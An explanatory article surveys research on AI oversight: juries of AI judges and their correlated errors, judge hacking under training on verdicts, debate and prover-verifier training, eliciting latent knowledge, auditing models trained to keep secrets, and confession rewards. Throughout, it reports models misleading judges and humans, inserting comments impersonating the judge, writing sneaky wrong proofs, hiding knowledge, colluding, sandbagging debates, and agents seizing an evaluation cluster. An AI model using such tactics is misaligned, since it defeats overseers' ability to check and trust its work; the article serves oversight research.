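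Suppose each of five judges always gets a fixed 10% of claims wrong and the rest right. A liar who knows one judge's weaknesses can beat her every time by picking a claim from her 10%. To beat a majority of the five, he needs a claim that at least three of them get wrong. If their weaknesses are independent, only about nine claims in 1,000 would fool the panel, compared with about 100 that would fool a particular judge.

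A liar who can search all 1,000 claims will still find one of the nine that mislead the jury. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to test a jury on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards. Most experiments instead measure average accuracy on claims the researchers chose. If all five judges share the same weakness, the liar again has 100 claims to choose from.

There is some evidence that pooling human judgments helps slightly. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and counted votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people. Most of this improvement came from reading the debate. Individual judges in the same pool were right 61% of the time after reading it, so voting added between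 one and four points.

Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judges who discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the claims, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Discussion can correct a mistake, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the others. Separate votes at least preserve whatever independence the judges have.

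### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In each panel of three, they gave two copies the same general belief and the third the opposite belief, and they made the majority wrong in half of the panels. Voting raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 53.8%, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Because half the majorities started out wrong, a vote was unlikely to score much above 50% unless the debate changed the judges' minds. The result illustrates how shared errors limit a vote's accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often real judges share errors.

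Making the copies agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that began with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion. In discussions without this requirement, judges who were right but outnumbered gave in 26% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer only 18% of the time.

Diverse panels did better. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer (28%) than a right one (11%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers also gave these judges different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. They didn't test voting with diverse panels, the arrangement that the blind-spot example supports.

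### How much the judges' mistakes overlap

The value of an extra vote depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for the variance of a panel's average error:

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If the judges are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance of their average vote is proportional to 1/K. In general, K correlated judges are equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.7, five judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to about 1.4.

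*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates this correlation for juries of copies of one model. On one benchmark, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. The paper models the overlap by letting the chance that a judge is right vary from question to question, following a beta distribution. For five judges who are each right 60% of the time, this method gives the following results.

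| Correlation between judges' errors | Accuracy of a majority of five (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 |
| 0.5 | 61.1 |
| 0.7 | 60.3 |
| 1 | 60.0 |

A correlation of only 0.2 between judges' errors removes more than half of the benefit of using a jury. On two benchmarks, predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that accounted for the correlation were typically within one point.

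Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixed juries were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. Its juries all used the same prompt, which may be one source of the shared mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences tied to model family in AI judges from all four families it tested, so the verdict on two competing answers can depend on which families make up the panel.

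Stronger judges can still share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took questions that a judge called Jev had confidently answered wrong and gave them to three higher-tier language models. On 82 of 83 questions, the middle verdict of the three matched Jev's wrong answer. The sample contains only mistakes that one judge was confident about, so the result doesn't show that AI judges share 99% of all their errors, but confident mistakes are the ones a panel most needs to correct. None of the paper's panels clearly beat the best individual judge on any task, though this comparison favors the individual judge because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the scores.

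Laddha and colleagues reached a similar result with 16 small open models that judged whether an answer was right after seeing the correct one. The best individual judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of all possible three-model juries from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. They conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes. Having the models debate their verdicts lowered accuracy in every version they tried. The task mostly required comparing two answers, so the models might share more or fewer errors on questions where they have to work out the truth themselves.

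An overseer could respond by trusting agreement among AI judges less. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for panel approvals that may be a false consensus because the judges tend to miss the same factual errors, and sends those cases to be checked against sources. This works only if suitable sources exist. The other approach is to choose judges whose mistakes differ, but Laddha and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, which an overseer doesn't know when the system is in use.

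## What happens when the informed party is trained on the judge's verdicts

Training a model on a judge's verdicts can lead it to the cases the judge gets wrong, even if the overseer doesn't know which cases those are. This can happen without the model planning to deceive the judge or knowing the judge's weak points.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write reports on photographs of roofs, and a judge approves or rejects each one. She approves 80% of correct reports, 20% of clumsy wrong ones and 95% of polished wrong ones. At first, 60% of the reports are correct, 39% are clumsy and wrong, and 1% are polished and wrong, so her verdicts are right 79% of the time. The polished wrong reports mislead her in fewer than one case in 100, so they would barely affect her score on a test of accuracy.

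Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of report by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Reports she approves (%) | Reports that are correct (%) | Verdicts that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 60 | 79 |
| 5 | 81 | 96 | 77 |
| 20 | 85 | 66 | 54 |
| 40 | 94 | 6 | 9 |

The model improves at first because correct reports win approval far more often than clumsy errors do. Once the clumsy errors are gone, it can gain approval only by replacing correct reports with polished errors. The judge treats each kind of report as she did at the start, but nearly all the reports she now sees are of the kind she can't judge. This is called judge hacking. A developer without an answer key would see only the approval column, which rises throughout.

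### People as judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval also misleads human judges. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks: answering a two-choice question about a long story and arguing for the answer, and writing a program to solve a contest problem.

Asking people for a verdict at every step of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, they used reward models trained on earlier human judgments. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

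Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question about a story, which they could consult, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They approved more of the answers from after training, although the share of correct answers had barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
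|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's code was harder to read, so they had to rely on those tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. On the stories, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched to the other partway through.

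The story results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the start of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly but could still learn to persuade. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the reward models' information by design, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

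Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the judge hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment. The programming setup had similar but milder flaws. It cut off about a third of the problems, and its limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. The critics don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

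### A verifier that keeps learning

The judge in the roof example never learns from the polished errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained their judge in every round. They wanted the model to write solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility. When they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

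Their method uses a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It learns from known answers and a balanced mix of solutions by provers from earlier rounds.
2. They give the prover one of two roles at random. A "helpful" prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover should write a wrong solution that convinces it.
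3. They train the prover against the current verifier. A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing ones earn more.
4. They start the next round by training the verifier on a mix that includes the new solutions.

In the next round of the roof example, the judge would see many polished errors labelled as wrong, and she should approve fewer of them. Kirchner and colleagues found that their verifiers became harder to fool. The helpful prover also solved more problems in later rounds, though still fewer than a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

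The effects carried over to people, which surprised the researchers. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Making solutions easy for a small model to check therefore seems to make them easier for people to check. But the same training taught the model to write errors that people are more likely to miss.

The method needs questions with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. An overseer whose model outperforms every expert would have to train on easier questions, where the answers are known, and hope that the model's solutions stay legible on harder ones.

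### Early debate training

Even if the judge has no answer key, an opponent might be able to show the judge what is wrong with a well-argued wrong answer. The first experiments that trained debaters used stories the judge could not see. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for each of two answers without seeing the opposing argument. The argument the judge preferred received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the other received a penalty of the same size.

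The judge was also trained on the correct answers. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Training the debaters made them more convincing, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* presents its results as the first evidence that training the debaters improves the judge's verdicts. But the researchers assigned the answers in both experiments, so neither experiment shows whether training improves the answers a model gives on its own.

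### A frozen judge and a trained critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model in training, called the policy, choose its own answers and measured whether those answers improved. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen so that it couldn't learn from its mistakes. The judge could solve about 67% of the difficult competition mathematics problems used as tasks. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

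One round of debate training worked as follows:

1. Alice, the policy in its first role, writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If she wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
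5. The shared model learns from both roles.

The two rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy with the judge but without Bob, and with the true answers in place of the judge. In the runs with a judge, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

To detect judge hacking, they tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

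$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, b the share of wrong answers it accepts, p the share of all answers that are right, and q the share of all answers it accepts. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61. After the informed party learns to hack the judge, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall only from 84% to 72%, but its MCC would fall to 0.20 because it would accept almost every answer.

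Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the roof example, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With Bob, the MCC held up for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. On problems the model hadn't trained on, peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR), with judge-only training as the floor, is

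$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap. The gap is so narrow that an error of one point in debate's score would change that figure by 21 percentage points. The researchers ran the judge-only training three times, debate four times and training on true answers once. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak score is really higher than that of judge-only training, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

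The peak accuracies also make training with the judge alone look better than it is, because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy lasted than that its peak was two points higher.

The overseer wouldn't notice anything wrong by testing the model on new problems if she still relied on the judge. The reward rose on new problems too, and the gap between training and new problems was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are more specific to each problem, whereas a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, so a trick that fools the judge carries over easily.

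One such trick, which Alice developed in the runs without Bob, was to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice didn't develop this habit, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

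Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions instead of rating one, the hacking happened faster. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

### Weaker judges and disobedient debaters

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked it faster. A critique from Bob slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, perhaps because that judge could reason more on its own.

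The weakened judge made better decisions with the rebuttal even though the debates were often crude. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and she replied with accusations, bold type and capital letters.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to its usual level. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Bob also learned to ignore an instruction. In the main experiment, the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, but he attacked nearly all of them after training because he earned more when Alice lost.

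Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a habit of deception acquired in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

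### When the critic hacks the judge

These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding them. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. They think Bob has a built-in advantage because he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will withstand whatever he says.

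The developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob can mislead the judge without ruining her training, as long as right answers still earn her more than wrong ones. Suppose the judge would approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and Bob's harsh critiques cut those figures to 30% and 5%. If 80% of Alice's answers are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 86% to 43%. But a right answer now earns her six times as much as a wrong one, so she still has a reason to be right. She would lose that reason if Bob could make the judge reject every answer.

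This may explain a result from a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's answers in that experiment became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems explains much of the difference. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems and judge solutions almost perfectly, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. A critic that mostly sees right answers has few real errors to point out, so it has more incentive to invent them. But Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their own runs without word limits, so the limits may matter as much as the difficulty.

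A 150-word limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error. The researchers trained Bob separately, using the true answers, to see how good a critic he could be. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that it didn't change them readily enough. Giving Bob more knowledge wouldn't solve either problem.

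### Selecting answers instead of training

The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training without changing a model's weights. For each question, Gould and colleagues in the group had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Best-of-n selection then draws n solutions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If there are N solutions, the one ranked k-th from the bottom wins with probability

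$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is chosen 2% of the time when n is 1 and 18% when n is 10. The researchers could also select the most damaging critiques this way, to test the effects of a better critic and a better proposer separately.

One experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker open model as the judge, on 28 questions involving programs, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone raised approval but lowered accuracy, a pattern known as judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on programs and proofs. Adding a rebuttal as well helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

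Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one barely changed accuracy overall. A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one.

Stronger critiques did help on some programming questions, usually by giving a counterexample. One faulty program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a walk that starts between two dead ends, the formula gives 6 steps. The correct answer is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. A weak critique also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The stronger critique was right that the formula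 failed, but its arithmetic was also wrong, and the judge accepted it.

The finding that a better critic adds little seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which training against a frozen critic was no better than training with the judge alone. They concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The difference between selection and training may explain the conflict. Selection only chooses among answers the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas training can develop a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may handle ordinary mistakes but not a new trick, while a critic who is also learning may find a way to counter it. Arcadia Alignment's researchers likewise suggest that a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one, which their selection may have been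 too weak to bring about.

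## When a true answer and a believable answer earn the same score

Judge hacking starts when a judge approves a wrong answer. A developer could try to prevent it by training a model only on questions the judge can answer with certainty. But the developer wants to use the model on questions the judge can't answer, and two models that agree on everything the judge can check may disagree on those.

### The diamond in the vault

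Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond. The system controls a building with too many sensors and moving parts for the owner to operate herself. It uses a predictor that takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and works out what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the owner would rate best.

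Most of these sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, so she judges them by the video. One sequence might stop a burglar. Another might let him take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look just as good. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a sequence that fooled all of them.

To predict the video correctly, however, the predictor must represent the picture somewhere in its calculation, even though the video shows only a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. If the owner could ask whether the diamond was still on its pedestal and get an honest "no", she could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

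The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions in plain language. They train it on cases simple enough for the owner to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly when she can't. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding a training method that reliably produces an honest reporter.

### Two reporters with the same score

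Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculation that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what the owner would conclude from them.

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the owner both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator searches these variables for the diamond and converts its position into a phrase the owner would use, such as "in the robber's bag". The simulator runs the owner's net on the video without using these variables.

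Suppose the owner trains a reporter by asking it in each of 100 cases whether the diamond is on the pedestal. She gives it one point for each answer that matches hers.

| Cases | What the camera shows | True answer | Translator | Simulator | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| 20 | An empty pedestal | No | No | No | 20 |
| 10 | A picture of the diamond, with its edge visible | No | No | No | 10 |
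| Case 101 | A flawless picture of the diamond | No | No | Yes | Not scored |

Both reporters score 100, and they disagree only on case 101. Adding that case to the training set would favor the simulator, because the owner would believe the video and mark the simulator's answer correct. Mistakes in the first 100 cases would also favor the simulator. If she had misjudged two of them, a perfect simulator would reproduce her errors and still score 100, while the translator would score 98.

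If she makes no mistakes, both reporters get the same score, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. It might well be the translator, since the predictor has already computed where the diamond is. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works whatever the predictor looks like inside. They test each idea in a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case where it could produce a dishonest reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method, so their counterexamples show that a remedy can fail without showing that it usually would.

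They also restrict the problem to clear cases, which avoids some of the difficulty of saying what a model believes. A case counts only if the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer, while correctly predicting the effects of the fact it denies.

### Better-informed judges

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the owner, then use that person's account of what happened as the correct answer. Suppose people can think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, but the owner checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the owner now loses points, because its answer contradicts the operator's account.

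But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would match the operator's answers in training but still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The owner could also use AI assistants to learn what she is missing. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling might all help her do this. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they find. The remaining obstacle is computing power. Training can produce a network that predicts how proteins fold without anyone being able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does, and a system that could also explain it might need far more computing power. If the owner doesn't have enough for assistants that can teach her everything the predictor has learned, a reporter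 can simulate the best-informed version of her that her computing power allows, and again get every training case right.

A more speculative remedy, imitative generalization, searches for the change to the owner's picture of the world that would most improve her predictions. This might close the gap in knowledge, but the best picture for making predictions might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". The owner would then have an accurate model of the video but not know how to use it to find out about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching her concepts to the model's ontology identification.

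### Simpler and faster reporters

Developers who can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers might be able to do so by how the reporters are built. A human simulator has to contain a model of how the owner thinks, whereas a translator needs only a mapping between her concepts and the predictor's. The developers could therefore favor the translator by penalizing complexity.

Whether this works depends on the size of the predictor. Suppose a description of the owner's thinking takes a million lines of code, however large the predictor is, and the dictionary takes one line for every thousand variables in the predictor. With 100 million variables, the dictionary takes 100,000 lines, so the translator is simpler than the simulator. With 10 billion, it takes 10 million lines, so the simulator is simpler.

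Penalizing computing time runs into a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues find it more promising. The translator can save time by reusing the predictor's work, while the simulator has to reason from the video each time. But the simulator may be faster if the training cases are easy for a person to think through and the translator has to consult a huge number of variables. Harder cases help only if the translator can solve them, and some, such as an encrypted message, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could give the translator a lasting advantage.

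Developers could also penalize a reporter for relying on late parts of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has determined that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator needs the rest of the video, because the picture in front of the camera might later tear and reveal the theft.

This penalty fails if a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have determined whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already predict that the owner will believe it is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point answers early but incorrectly.

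The developers could also test the reporter on other predictors and penalize it for working with too many. A translator depends on the details of one predictor, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. This takes little extra code if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics with a few laws and a vast number of atoms would be.

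### Consistent answers

The owner might also compare the reporter's answers to different cases. Suppose two cases are almost identical, but the edge of the picture is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, the owner has reason to suspect that the visible edge determined its answer. To keep up the deception, a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across many cases without knowing which ones the owner will compare, and at some point this might take more computation than answering honestly.

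The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers would look consistent to the owner. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They also argue that the effort this takes depends mostly on how the owner thinks, so with a large enough predictor it could take less work than translation. But they consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may yet give the translator a decisive advantage. Scoring reports against each other has a related weakness, because reports can agree without being true.

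None of these remedies solves the problem in every case, but nobody has proved that a solution is impossible. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at about 50%. The arguments are theoretical, since nobody trained the reporters they describe.

### When an opponent exposes the gap

An opponent who knows about the picture in front of the camera could tell the owner, but he'll do so only if it helps him win the debate. Honesty helps him win only if the owner, as judge, accepts sound objections more often than unsound ones. If she can send a guard to look behind the picture, she might accept 90% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones, in which case the honest debater wins 90% of the time.

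If a judge has only the video, she can't tell a true claim of invisible tampering from an invented one, so the honest debater wins no more often than the liar. An opponent is useful when he can turn hidden knowledge into something she can check. He can't do that if she can't understand the explanation, or if he faces an obfuscated argument and can't find the error himself.

The two informed parties may also cooperate. Suppose two copies of a model hold many debates, regularly swap sides, and split one point in each debate. Because the total is fixed, each copy averages half a point whether they always expose each other's lies or never do. A model with any reason to keep the owner uninformed could therefore stay silent about the lies in both roles without lowering its average score.

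A single debater can still gain by breaking the agreement. If exposing a lie wins 90% of the time and staying silent wins half the time, exposing it earns an average of 0.4 more points per debate, so training should reinforce it. But training can reward only what a model does. If a debater breaks the agreement once in a million debates and the developers run 10,000, there is about a 1% chance that training will ever reward it.

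Groups of models have already worked against their testers. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discuss the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. The incident doesn't show how debaters would behave, because nobody was rewarding those agents for exposing one another.

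### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can study part of the problem by giving a model a secret themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. In one setting, the model tailors its replies to a female user but, when asked, denies knowing that the user is a woman. Another language model, the auditor, then tries to guess the secret using techniques, some of which use only the trained model's text while others also examine its internal workings.

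The most effective techniques in every setting were prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model finish it. For example, the auditor might start a reply with "In choosing my words for this user, I assumed that she or he was". The model has learned to deny its knowledge when asked, but apparently not to hide it when continuing a sentence. A homeowner can't start her roofer's confession for him and have him finish it.

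The result is encouraging because it doesn't require a judge who already knows the answer. But the researchers, unlike an overseer, knew that each model had a secret and could tell whether the auditor had guessed it. The secret about the user was also a single fact that was easy to state, so the auditor didn't have to match the model's concepts to human ones. And a developer who really wanted a model to hide something could also train it to resist prefill attacks.

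Knowing beforehand that a secret exists makes a large difference to how far a report of one can be trusted. Suppose a technique finds a secret in 80% of the models that have one and wrongly reports one in 10% of the others. If half of the models have secrets, 89% of its reports are right. If only one model in 100 has a secret, about 7% are right, and the overseer has no answer key to check which ones.

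### Paying for a confession

A model may also hide what it did while producing an answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to counter this by asking the model for a separate confession. The developers judge the main answer on correctness, style, safety and other qualities, but the confession only on honesty. If the model admits that it cheated on a test or ignored an instruction, the admission raises its reward for the confession and doesn't lower its reward for the answer.

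OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, using stress tests designed to provoke scheming, cheating and disregard for instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. The model first answers the user as usual, then reports on that answer when prompted by a separate system message. The report should contain the stated and implied aims of the task, an analysis of whether the answer met them, and anything the model was unsure about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*.

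Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and earns one point for its answer. It can earn a second point by admitting it cheated, and the grader catches 40% of false denials.

| What happens to the answer's point if the grader learns of the cheating | Model admits it | Model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses it | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The model keeps it | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If confessing loses the model the point for its answer, it scores higher on average by denying, because it keeps both points in the 60% of cases where the grader is fooled. Confessing scores higher if the model keeps that point whatever it says. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this second arrangement to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

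OpenAI's researchers hypothesize that a model is less likely to game a reward for honesty than the usual reward for the task. This depends on whether the grader catches false denials. If she never does, admission and denial both earn 2.0 points, so the reward doesn't favor an honest model over a human simulator, which would confess only to what she could discover for herself.

Stress tests make the grader's job easier because the developers design each one to provoke a particular kind of misbehaviour and know what to look for. In ordinary use, perhaps nobody knows there is anything to confess. The method also can't reveal mistakes the model is unaware of. The researchers attribute most inaccurate confessions to the model's confusion rather than to deliberate concealment.

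Even so, separating the two rewards avoids a problem with punishing bad behaviour. Christiano and Wiblin report that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. A model that keeps its gains after confessing still has an incentive to cheat, but it has one less reason to hide the cheating.

### Systems far beyond the judge

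ELK is hardest when a system knows far more than its judge could ever learn. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about such systems tend to hope that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, so that the counterexamples never arise in practice. Otherwise, they tend to hope that developers can get by with weaker systems, which debate and similar methods can still oversee, until those systems help find something better.

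*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what would have to be true for debate to work as a way of overseeing superhuman systems. Debate would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees about exploration, in which a model tries new behaviour during training. Without those guarantees, two debaters might never try exposing each other. If all three conditions hold, debate should reward the behaviour the developers want.

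A model might still behave well only because it is in training. The sketch proposes to keep training it while it is in use, but claims this is enough only where the stakes are low. If the vault held thousands of cheap parcels, the owner could discover some thefts later and use them to correct the system, but if it holds one irreplaceable diamond, a single case like number 101 is enough to lose it.

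The theorems behind debate often show that honesty is always a winning strategy, but not that it is the only one. A system that cared about something other than winning could also lose debates on purpose, and the judge might not be able to tell.

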